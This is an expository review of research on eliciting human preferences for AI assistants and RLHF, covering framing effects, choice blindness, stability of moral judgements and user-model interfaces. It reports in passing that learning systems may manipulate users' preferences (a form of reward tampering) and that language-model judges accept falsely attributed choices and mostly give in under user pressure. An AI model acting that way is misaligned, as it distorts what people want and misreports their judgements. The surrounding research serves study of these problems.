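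Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a reversal more worrying for value conflicts. They described two road safety programmes for a country where about 600 people a year die in traffic accidents. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. Of the participants asked to choose between them, 67% picked X. Other participants saw the programmes with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost of X, for example, would consider $55 million too much and so implicitly prefer Y. By this measure, only 4% preferred X.

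Tversky, Sattath and Slovic concluded that people give the more prominent attribute more weight when they choose than when they match. A person choosing between options that trade lives against money can justify the choice by saying that lives matter more. If they have to fill in a number instead, they must consider how many lives and how much money. A forced choice between two values may therefore favour whichever sounds more important, even when the amount at stake is small. If the exercise user thinks that health matters more than work, they may choose the short sessions for that reason, without considering how much they would need those 20 minutes on the night before a deadline.

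An assistant could use a matching question instead, such as "how much later would you be willing to finish work to fit in a 20-minute session?", but the answer may imply something the user would reject. Programme X saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $610,000 per life, and the matching answers imply that nearly everyone thought this too expensive. Many of them might have rejected that conclusion if asked about it. The experiment shows that the two methods can give opposite answers, but not that matching gets closer to what people want. When the methods disagree, the assistant has a good reason not to change the user model yet.

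### Which considerations come to mind first

Query theory is a proposed mechanism for some of these effects. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan introduced it in 2007 to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. On their account, people construct a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why would I want this?" and "why would I not?" They take these one at a time, and the first produces more and richer answers, partly because thinking of those answers makes it harder to think of opposing ones.

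To test this, Johnson and his colleagues had people list their thoughts while they set a price, then scored the order of those thoughts. The score takes the median position of thoughts against the item, subtracts the median position of thoughts in its favour, doubles the difference, and divides by the total number of thoughts. If someone lists three thoughts in favour and then three against, the median positions are 2 and 5, so the score is 2 × (5 − 2) / 6 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so sellers tended to think of the item's good points earlier than buyers did. More persuasively, when the researchers told people to begin with the question they would normally ask second, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared.

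David Hardisty, Johnson and Elke Weber (2010) applied the theory in a study where 898 Americans chose between otherwise identical products, one of which included a surcharge for carbon emissions, called either a "tax" or an "offset". Republicans and independents were less willing to pay the surcharge when it was called a tax, while the label made no difference to Democrats. Hardisty and his colleagues attributed this to the word "tax" leading some participants to think of objections first.

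An assistant that takes its value of f from other users may be wrong about a particular user, because the same phrase can strongly affect one person and not another, depending on what they associate with it. "Work comes first" may remind one user of a promotion and another of the year they burned out. As a simple check, the assistant could ask the user for one reason on each side before showing the options, and vary which side it asks about first. If the user's choice changes with the order, they probably had no settled preference.

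### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people treat certain values as protected, meaning they say they would not trade them for any amount of something else. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a young boy's life-saving transplant or save the hospital $1 million. In another version, the administrator had to choose which of two children would get the transplant. Participants disapproved when he thought for a long time about the boy and the money, even if he then chose the boy. When the choice was between two children, they thought better of him for taking his time.

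Both versions involve a scarce resource and a child who may die, and the money in the first could presumably have helped other patients. Tetlock has argued that people can therefore make a forbidden trade-off acceptable by describing it as one between two protected values or by leaving the exchange vague. In a 2003 review, he reported that people objected less to a fictional commission that traded lives against money when it justified the decision in general moral language than when it spelled out the sums.

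The exercise user may well refuse to answer "Is this deadline worth more than your health?" They will probably answer "You have promised your team a draft and yourself three sessions, so which should move?", which describes the same Thursday conflict. The assistant shouldn't take the refusal to mean that health outweighs everything else. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people who called a value absolute would compromise it when the loss was small or unlikely enough. But the user's answer to the second question may depend on not noticing what they are giving up, so it is a doubtful basis for a lasting update.

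### Training people to fit the model

In all of these studies, the researchers wanted to find out how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer so that an algorithm could learn more from them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's comparisons. It needs a preference model, a rule that links what people value to the options they pick. If people use a different rule, the system learns the wrong values. Researchers usually address this by looking for a better rule, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the rule and tried to get people to follow it.

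Participants watched a van drive around a grid. Most moves lost a point, a coin earned one, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Everyone learned these values first, so the researchers knew what counted as good driving. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

The first preference model, called partial return, assumes that people prefer the route with the higher score so far. The second assumes that they prefer the route with less regret, where

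regret = best possible score from the start − (score so far + best possible score from where the route ends)

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. One route goes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. The other ends on a coin six moves from the destination and scores −2. The second route is better by partial return. But the van can still finish with 46 points after the first route and only 43 after the second, so the regrets are 0 and 3, and the first route is better by regret. The difference is like that between asking the exercise user which week went better and asking in which week they made better decisions.

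Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, they showed people each route's score or regret next to the picture, without telling them to use it. In the second, they trained people, with practice and feedback, to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule.

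| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
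| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers and training both had large effects, but showing the numbers isn't practical because it requires knowing in advance what the person values. Training for regret did not carry over to the second game, which had a spaceship, a different map and different point values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, and participants trained for regret did report more trouble focusing than those trained for partial return. Their answers also had less room to improve, since the control group already followed the regret rule most of the time.

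Changing the question is the intervention closest to a framing question. It raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points but had no measurable effect on agreement with regret. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In this version, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge a route by where the van ended up. Agreement with that rule rose from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could easily be chance. By a more sensitive statistical measure, the question unintentionally brought answers significantly closer to the regret model. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the original question experiment by voting among themselves, and the mixed results suggest that expert intuition is not enough to judge whether a question will work.

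The training and question experiments had only nine or ten participants per group, each giving about 50 answers. The significance tests compare answers rather than people, so they probably overstate the certainty. The exclusions are also a concern. In the question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people for poor understanding or attention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained for regret, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training. Trained participants also got a question that named the rule ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so some of the training effect may come from the wording.

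### Better data or preferences made to fit

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they do not aim to change what people value, only how they express it. Their design supports this up to a point, because the value of a coin or a sheep was the same for everyone, so participants had no reason to want something different after training. The researchers also fitted reward functions to the answers and checked how well a van would drive if it followed them. In most conditions, answers from the influenced group produced near-perfect driving more often than answers from the control group, but training for partial return in the original game made the results worse because of a known weakness in learning from that rule. On this reading, people give more useful answers when they understand the question.

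The other reading starts from how much participants agreed with the rules they were taught. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained for regret gave their rule an average of 6.3, and those trained for partial return gave theirs 4.2. Yet the second group applied its rule about as consistently as the first, and in the later experiment kept applying it in a new game. So people will follow a rule they only half accept if the interface teaches it to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention that a developer might want people to follow a particular model because it simplifies the algorithm or reduces the data it needs. That would benefit the developer, but it isn't evidence that the answers are closer to what people want.

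The forum post *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* warns that a system that learns from people's feedback may influence their preferences as it learns. The post treats this as a special case of reward tampering, where a system interferes with the signal that measures its success. The van experiment could rule out such influence fairly well because the correct answers were known, but an assistant has no correct answers to check against. If it teaches its user to judge a week by how much work got done, the user's answers will become more consistent and the user model will predict them better, whether or not the user is better off.

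The better-data reading is convincing for the van but unproven for the exercise user. To support it for the exercise user, the assistant would need evidence from outside its own interface, for example that a month later, users who got the new question were happier with their week than users who got the old one. A higher rate of agreement with its own model wouldn't count. The study suggests a safer use of the technique, which is to ask different questions on purpose and store the answers separately. In its example, a system learns from partial return that winning the lottery is better than losing, and from regret that buying a ticket is a poor decision. An assistant could likewise store "the week without training went better" and "skipping was the wrong call" as two facts about the same user.

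### Designing the question

Neutral wording is hard to find. "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral question in the van experiment, and people still answered it mostly by the regret rule. James Druckman (2001) gave both descriptions at once in the disease problem, so that the certain programme read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Each option in the exercise question should therefore state both what the user keeps and what they give up, as in "no sessions until the deadline, which frees three hours for work" and "three 20-minute sessions, which take an hour from work". This makes the options longer, so someone in a hurry may not read them to the end.

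Counterbalancing deals with the remaining bias, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Order clearly matters in the query theory experiments, so it makes sense to vary it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed the two routes in random order and also added a copy of every answer with the order swapped, which stops the algorithm from learning a preference for the first position. But the swapped copies can't correct an answer that the order has already changed. Varying the wording for a single user is riskier. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When good is stickier than bad*, showed people an issue in one frame and then in the opposite one, and found that the first frame can linger and weaken the second. When the issue was a possible loss, negative descriptions lingered more than positive ones. A user who has read "drop your training" may still have it in mind when the assistant later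 asks about "a break", so the effects of the two wordings may not cancel out. That is another reason to compare wordings across users.

The evidence on a "neither" or "it depends" option is mixed. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson (2003) found that letting people decline to choose changes the relative popularity of the remaining options, and that compromise options lose the most. Some forced answers must therefore have been a way to avoid deciding. But Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found that offering a "no opinion" option in surveys did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Many people seemed to use it to save effort, including some who could have given a meaningful answer.

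In the van study, people could answer "can't tell", but the researchers discarded those answers. In the training experiment, they made up 27 of 500 answers in the control group, nine in the group trained for regret and three in the group trained for partial return. Training may have helped people decide, or it may have given them a rule to apply when they had no preference. The researchers could no longer use the data to help distinguish these explanations once they had dropped the undecided answers. An assistant should keep such answers and ask anyone who taps "it depends" what it depends on. If the exercise user replies "on whether I've slept", the assistant has learned something it could not have learned from a choice of A or B.

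## Experiments on whether people repeat and recognise their own choices

If the exercise user picks A before one deadline and B before the next, how to interpret the change depends on how often people change an answer for no particular reason. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this for a moral choice. Participants read about two fictional patients who needed a kidney transplant and chose which one should get the only kidney available. They answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with only the order of the patients and their listed features changed.

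The main study described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for it and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. An earlier study with 30 recruits, 19 of whom were included in the analysis, gave similar but milder results. Many people dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful than average.

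Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often, so someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. On three easy questions, where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was at least 99%. On three questions that divided the participants, it was 86% to 88%. Given that average and the spread around it, two answers from the same person to one of these divisive questions would differ about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six questions. The measure slightly overstates stability, since someone who flipped a coin on all 20 presentations of a question would score about 59% on average.

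Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the hard cases, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case). The amount of information doesn't explain them well either, because stability was still 99% in one easy case where the patients differed on all five features. The best predictor was how similarly the participant prioritised the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and used it to give every patient a priority score. In the hard cases, stability rose with the gap between the two patients' scores (a rank correlation of 0.54).

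The logistic model predicts this pattern, which is a problem for framing questions because an assistant asks them when two values conflict and the choice may be close.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate predictive model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, because even models trained on answers from a fixed rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

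### Noise, a changed mind or indifference

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average. The researchers grouped participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to each session. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. This may be because they worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or because they got tired, which would favour their earlier ones. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures and kept changing the weight they gave to each feature. For this group, models trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead they predicted. Keswani and colleagues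 conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, rarely show why a particular person changed.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) looked for signs that people had changed their minds for a reason. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked about the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and these ratings moved by 3.56 points, a large change for a scale that short. The extreme subject matter probably doesn't explain these changes, because *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared such dilemmas with general moral statements and found similar stability.

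If people had really changed their minds, their new ratings should last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited all participants back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241. Ratings that had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again in the third. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings. Most of the instability therefore looks like noise, although people don't always know or report why they changed.

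An assistant could use the same test, but a third answer gives limited evidence of whether the user's preference changed. Suppose the exercise user answers A, then B, then B, and is 80% reliable, as in the earlier examples. If A and B are equally likely to be the starting preference, this sequence is 3.25 times as likely from someone who switched preferences after the first answer as from someone who never switched. But if only one user in ten switches between two deadlines, the probability that this user switched is only 27%. The sequence A, B, A is equally likely whether the user switched after the first answer or never switched.

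The user may also be indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who gives two patients similar priority could pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without being inconsistent. They add that the patients would not be indifferent, so a system that allocates kidneys cannot ignore the difference. The exercise user's case is easier because they live with the result themselves. If they don't mind which plan they get, either will do and the assistant can stop asking. But a user torn between two things they care about a great deal gives the same mixture of answers as one who doesn't care, and the choice of plan may matter a lot to the torn user. An "either is fine" button would help tell the two apart.

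### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers can test whether people repeat an answer by asking the question again, and whether they recognise it through experiments on choice blindness. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. They explained their choice by differences they thought they had seen. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue this work, which they say researchers had cited constantly but not built on.

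Secretly swapping a person's choice can show whether that individual gives a false reason for it, whereas the stockings experiment shows only that position influenced the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%). They detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even when the count included people who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

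Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between swapped and ordinary choices. Some explanations for swapped choices fit only the face the person was now holding, while others fit only the face they had first chosen. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled.

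Most people don't need to remember which of two strangers looks nicer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions instead, with 160 people they approached in a park. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden. When they turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off, which reversed the meaning of two statements (changing "forbidden" to "permitted", for example) but left the ratings the same. The experimenters then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

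Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either on the spot or in the interview afterwards. But 69% of them missed at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reversals they missed were large, averaging 4.4 points. Careless reading may explain some of this, since one changed word in a long sentence is easy to miss. The experimenters tried to prevent that by repeating each position back ("so you do agree that...") before asking for reasons. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) describes a similar manipulation in which participants corrected 61% of 161 altered questionnaire answers, though 72% of them missed at least one.

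### Swapped answers in AI training

In *Aligning to Illusions*, a single-author preprint, Wu (2026) applied this method to the kind of comparison people make for RLHF. Fifty people each read 20 conversations with two possible AI replies and picked the better reply. In four of the 20 cases, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

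The justifications were more mixed than that figure suggests. In 42 cases (21%), they relied on the content of the swapped reply. One person had picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet. In 69 cases (34.5%), the justification matched the person's original choice, which suggests that they still had their reason in mind but didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the text had changed. The remaining 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either reply, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models sorted the justifications and the results were checked manually, so the exact split is less certain than the number of objections. Nine people objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire.

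Wu's participants were also judging unfamiliar text rather than their own values. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of them may have had little preference to remember. The justification page showed only one of the two replies, which made the swap harder to spot.

Wu also tested 15 language models as possible substitutes for human judges. Each model picked a reply, and the next message calmly credited it with the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the error at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But the models could reread their first answer, including the reasons in it. When Wu had them give only a bare choice at first, four accepted the error significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Pressure had a much larger effect. When the user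 said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result is a reason for an assistant that consults its own records to store the user's exact words with each answer.

The last experiment measured how much wrong labels harm reward models, which score replies and are meant to give higher scores to the ones people prefer. Wu swapped a share of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the small model and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger one. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell only slightly. For the small model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped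 and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

Random errors weaken a preference in the data without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer one reply and 16% of the labels get flipped, about 70% of the labels still favour that reply. A model trained on them should be less confident but make the same pick. Errors in close comparisons do more harm. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap in scores, the signal almost disappeared, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gap left it mostly intact. Wu also had the reward models select the best of up to 64 replies. The benefit of selecting shrank as the errors increased, and at a 50% error rate selecting was no better than picking at random, though the faulty models' own scores kept going up. An assistant could miss a similar loss if it judges its user model only by how often the model predicts the next tap.

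Wu's study, including its 91% figure, doesn't estimate how many real labels are wrong. Failing to notice a swap doesn't make the original choice wrong, and ordinary annotation platforms don't swap people's answers.

### Whether asking "why?" verifies a choice

These experiments are fairly strong evidence that an assistant can't confirm a user's choice by asking "why?" and getting a good reason. Johansson and colleagues found that people explained choices they hadn't made with as much certainty and detail as choices they had. In Wu's study, the justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time. So a user could give a fluent, confident reason for an answer that was recorded incorrectly.

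The content of the reason is more informative. In Wu's data, 111 of the justifications for undetected swaps matched one of the two replies, and 69 of those (62%) matched the reply the person had picked, even though the other was on the screen. If the user in the exercise example has tapped A and explains that "even a short run helps me sleep", the assistant has good grounds to suspect a slip or a misreading. It should ask for the reason without showing the recorded answer, since a user who sees that answer can make up a reason to fit it.

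A reason that fits the answer doesn't show what caused it. A user who tapped A because it was at the top of the screen would probably say that the deadline matters, and believe it. Liscio and colleagues' use of written reasons has this problem. In the stockings experiment, researchers could have detected the effect of position by moving the stockings around, but not by asking people why they chose as they did. The assistant can learn from reasons what the user considers relevant, but it has to counterbalance the wording and order to find out how they affected the answer.

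### Showing users their recorded answers

Systems that let users inspect and correct their user model rely on them to notice mistakes. Suppose an assistant shows a user the record "before deadlines, you put work first" and the user doesn't object. If users never object to correct records, the strength of this evidence depends on how often they let false ones pass. In Hall and colleagues' moral survey, people let 53% of the false records pass, so no objection would favour the record being correct by 1 to 0.53, or about 1.9 to 1. With Wu's 91%, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Boerstler and colleagues' study also had a confirmation step, a window that showed which patient was about to get the kidney. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials for any repeated question, although 12% to 14% of their answers to the hard ones went against their usual choice. A confirmation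 step like this may catch accidental selections, but it won't catch judgements that change from day to day.

An objection is much stronger evidence, though it can also mislead. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they had reached them through an incorrect action.

The record may also change the preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier studies had found people liked the swapped-in option more within seconds of the choice. Wu cites two follow-ups by the Swedish researchers who ran the original experiments. In the 2014 study, swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and in the 2013 study, reversed answers about politics shifted people's voting intentions. Hall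 and colleagues suggest that because the experimenters never argued for anything, only the participants made a case for the reversed opinion, and they may have persuaded themselves more effectively than anyone else would have.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered participants' answers about political statements in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. An assistant could therefore ask "how well does this describe you?" instead of "is this right?", and repeat the original question if the reply is lukewarm.

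All of these studies showed people false records, so they don't establish that a true record would entrench an answer. An accurate reminder might only help the user remember. The more likely danger for an assistant is a record that goes beyond the answer, such as "work matters more to you than health" after a tap on A. Showing the user this record and asking them to explain it comes close to repeating the experiment, with the assistant's inference in place of the swapped card. Showing the exact option they tapped and the date would avoid this. The assistant should also hide the old answer when it repeats a question, because otherwise the user may copy it and their preferences will appear more stable than they are.

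### Whether people notice more when the conflict is their own

People may be more likely to notice that their choice has been swapped when the subject matters to them. At the time of the swap, participants noticed 9% of swaps for AI replies, 13% for faces and 41% for moral opinions, but the methods differed in many other ways, including whether people read their answers aloud. Within the moral survey, people were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement. Politically active participants also noticed more reversals when the statements were about current issues than when they were general principles.

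Participants in the moral survey who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, and participants missed 31.4% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings (1 or 9). *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found that the personal relevance of a choice didn't affect how often young participants noticed that it had been switched. So an assistant shouldn't assume that users will notice errors in their records because the subject is personal, or because they say it is important to them.

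People facing a value conflict are also likely to feel strongly about each value but only weakly prefer one option over the other. The exercise user may care deeply about their job and their health and still be nearly undecided about Thursday. Those feelings might help them notice a wrong record, but the kidney studies suggest that their answer to such a close question would be unstable anyway. They would also see the record days or weeks after choosing, whereas participants in the swap experiments had chosen only moments before.

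The exercise user has one advantage over those participants because the assistant acts on the answer. Someone who asked for short sessions and finds none in their calendar by Wednesday may well complain, even if they would have accepted a screen that said they had chosen A. The assistant could make a complaint more likely by mentioning the consequence when it happens, such as "I haven't booked any sessions this week because of your deadline", so that the user can object while there is still time to change it.

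## Studies of support agents that question users after a lapse

An assistant can ask about a skipped session instead of waiting for the user to notice it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente have studied such conversations, mostly about healthy habits, and their work comes closest to a test of framing questions. *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) describes a user much like the one in the exercise example. John wants to go to the gym regularly but skips several sessions because a work deadline could affect his chances of promotion.

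*Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) calls such a conversation an alignment dialogue and lists three reasons why an agent's advice may not suit the user. The agent may reason badly from a correct user model, the model may have been wrong from the start, or something may have changed, such as the user's circumstances, mood or goals. John's deadline is a change in circumstances, so the agent should keep his goal and record an exception. If he had skipped the same sessions because he had lost interest in the gym, the agent should change the goal.

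Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022), in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, give a more general reason for asking. They argue that a system can't learn personal values from current behaviour, because people who already acted in line with their values wouldn't need its support. This goes too far, because behaviour can be some evidence of people's values even when it doesn't fully match them.

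Asking users questions helps only if they understand what is being asked. Berka and colleagues built an agent that asked visually impaired people about their routes, abilities and values. They tested it with seven people, then tested a revised version with eight. They found four levels at which misunderstandings could arise between user and agent, and concluded that the agent should ask only about what its task requires.

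### A user model made of weights

The Delft group's user models link actions to values. Krupskis's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, describes a version in which every link has a weight of −10 (very negative), −5, 0, 5 or 10 (very positive). A context such as a party has its own weights, which the model adds to those of the action.

Suppose someone thinks drinking water is fairly acceptable socially (+5) but fairly unacceptable at a party (−5). The model keeps +5 as the general weight for water and stores −10 as the effect of the party, so the two add up to −5. This handles the scope of an update well, because an exception for parties, or for deadlines, leaves the general weight unchanged and the agent can use it again the next day.

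Because the scale stops at −10, one participant who had already given running that score could not show that they disliked running in the rain even more.

A bigger gap for value conflicts is that the weights describe how an action affects each value, not how much each value matters to the user. The model could record that a training session is good for John's health (+10) and bad for his career (−5). An agent that simply added these up would send him to the gym, even if he cared three times as much about his career as about his health. A framing question is meant to find out how much each value matters to him, so the assistant would need to store the answer outside these weights.

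### Comparison questions and isolation questions

In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft each built an interface for filling in these weights. Two were graphical, two used text and one used audio. All five used the same four situations: choosing a drink at a party, running in bad weather, eating out with friends, and going to bed early before a work deadline. Comparison questions asked, for example, how healthy water is compared with soda, while isolation questions asked about each drink separately.

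About 15 people tried each interface. A program turned their answers into weights, and the participants then changed any weight that seemed wrong. The students added up the sizes of these changes, counting a move from −10 to 0 as 10 points. A lower total was supposed to mean a more accurate model. The students also tried one another's interfaces, and the last column of the table gives their results.

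| Interface | Questions | Mean correction in points | Mean number of weights changed | Mean correction among the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical | Comparison | 36.87 | 5.33 | 50.5 |
| Graphical | Isolation | 8.00 | 1.33 | 17.5 |
| Text | Comparison | 9.67 | 0.80 | 55 |
| Text | Isolation | 30.87 | 5.07 | 40 |
| Audio | Isolation | 13.50 | 3.60 | 2.5 |

Isolation questions did much better than comparison questions in the graphical interfaces but much worse in the text interfaces. Krupskis calls this a contradiction and suspects that differences in procedure made the results unreliable.

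Chance is probably not the main problem. Krupskis's thesis has the placeholders "asd" and "m" where the p-values for the two graphical interfaces should be, but it reports the means and standard deviations. With 15 people per group, a standard t-test on the correction totals gives a p-value below 0.001.

The procedure is a more serious problem. Participants who used the text interface with comparison questions reviewed their weights alone, whereas Krupskis went through each weight with the participant. Krupskis also noticed that people reviewing alone were quicker to say they were satisfied. A total of 9.67 could mean that the model was good or that nobody checked it properly. In Hall and colleagues' moral survey, people let about half of the false records pass. The error can also go the other way. Krupskis warns that telling people to fix mistakes may make them suspicious of weights that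 were fine.

Mendez's (2023) thesis on the graphical interface with isolation questions, *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, lists the students' own corrections person by person. Each interface has only four results, and those for text with comparison questions range from 10 to 110 points. That interface came last on average, although it came second with the other participants. The students had designed the study and knew how the models worked, so they were not typical users and may have checked the weights more carefully.

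Vizuroiu (2023) concludes in *Accuracy of textual interfaces using comparative questions to elicit personal value-related information* that comparison questions were less effective than isolation questions. This fits the students' own results but not the 9.67 and 30.87 from the larger groups. Vizuroiu also found that accuracy fell when the context affected more values. This is discouraging for value conflicts, which always involve at least two values.

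None of these interfaces asked a framing question, and participants never had to choose because they answered on five-point scales with a neutral midpoint. Participants also hadn't lapsed. In the party scenario, they were told that they were huge fans of soda and had decided to drink it all night, then asked how healthy, enjoyable and socially acceptable water was by comparison. Any participant who disliked soda had to answer as if they loved it, then correct the resulting model to match their own tastes.

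### One answer turned into two weights

One likely cause of the large corrections is the rule Krupskis used to turn a comparison into weights. The program gave the first option the weight of the answer and the second option the negative of that weight.

Suppose a user thinks water is very healthy (+10) and soda doesn't affect health (0). They say that water is much healthier than soda. The program stores +10 for water and −10 for soda, so the user has to correct soda by 10 points, even though they answered honestly and the program followed its rule.

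A more cautious answer doesn't help. If the user says that water is somewhat healthier, the program stores +5 and −5, and both weights are wrong by 5 points. In general, if the user's real weights are x and y and the program stores a and −a, the total correction is

|x − a| + |y + a|

This can never be less than |x + y|, whatever the user answers. The stored weights can be right only if y = −x, so that one option is exactly as bad as the other is good. Someone who finds both drinks very enjoyable (+10 each) would call them equal, get two zeros and have to correct the weights by a total of 20 points.

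The 28 comparison questions covered 14 links between a situation and a value, and each link appeared once in general and once in context. If four of the 14 links were like the health example, the user would have to correct 40 points, which is more than the graphical interface's mean of 36.87.

The wording may add to the problem. Krupskis cites research suggesting that when people compare X with Y, they think mostly about X and overlook Y. A user who says that water is much healthier may mean only that water is very healthy. In that case, they have said almost nothing about soda, and its −10 comes entirely from the rule.

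Still, the rule can't explain the whole pattern. If it did, comparison questions should do badly in any interface that uses it, but they came last only in the students' own trials, not with the larger groups. The text interface with isolation questions also needed 30.87 points of corrections, even though isolation questions don't need such a rule because each option gets its own answer.

It is also unclear how much these errors would affect the agent's advice. When the user's real weights are 10 for water and 0 for soda and the program stores +5 and −5, both stored weights are wrong, but the gap between them is still 10. An agent choosing between the two drinks needs only the gap, so it would give the right advice, even though the correction total counts this as a 10-point failure.

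The errors matter more when a third option comes up. If the agent has stored −10 for soda and the user rates fruit juice at −5, the agent will treat juice as healthier, although the user considers soda healthier.

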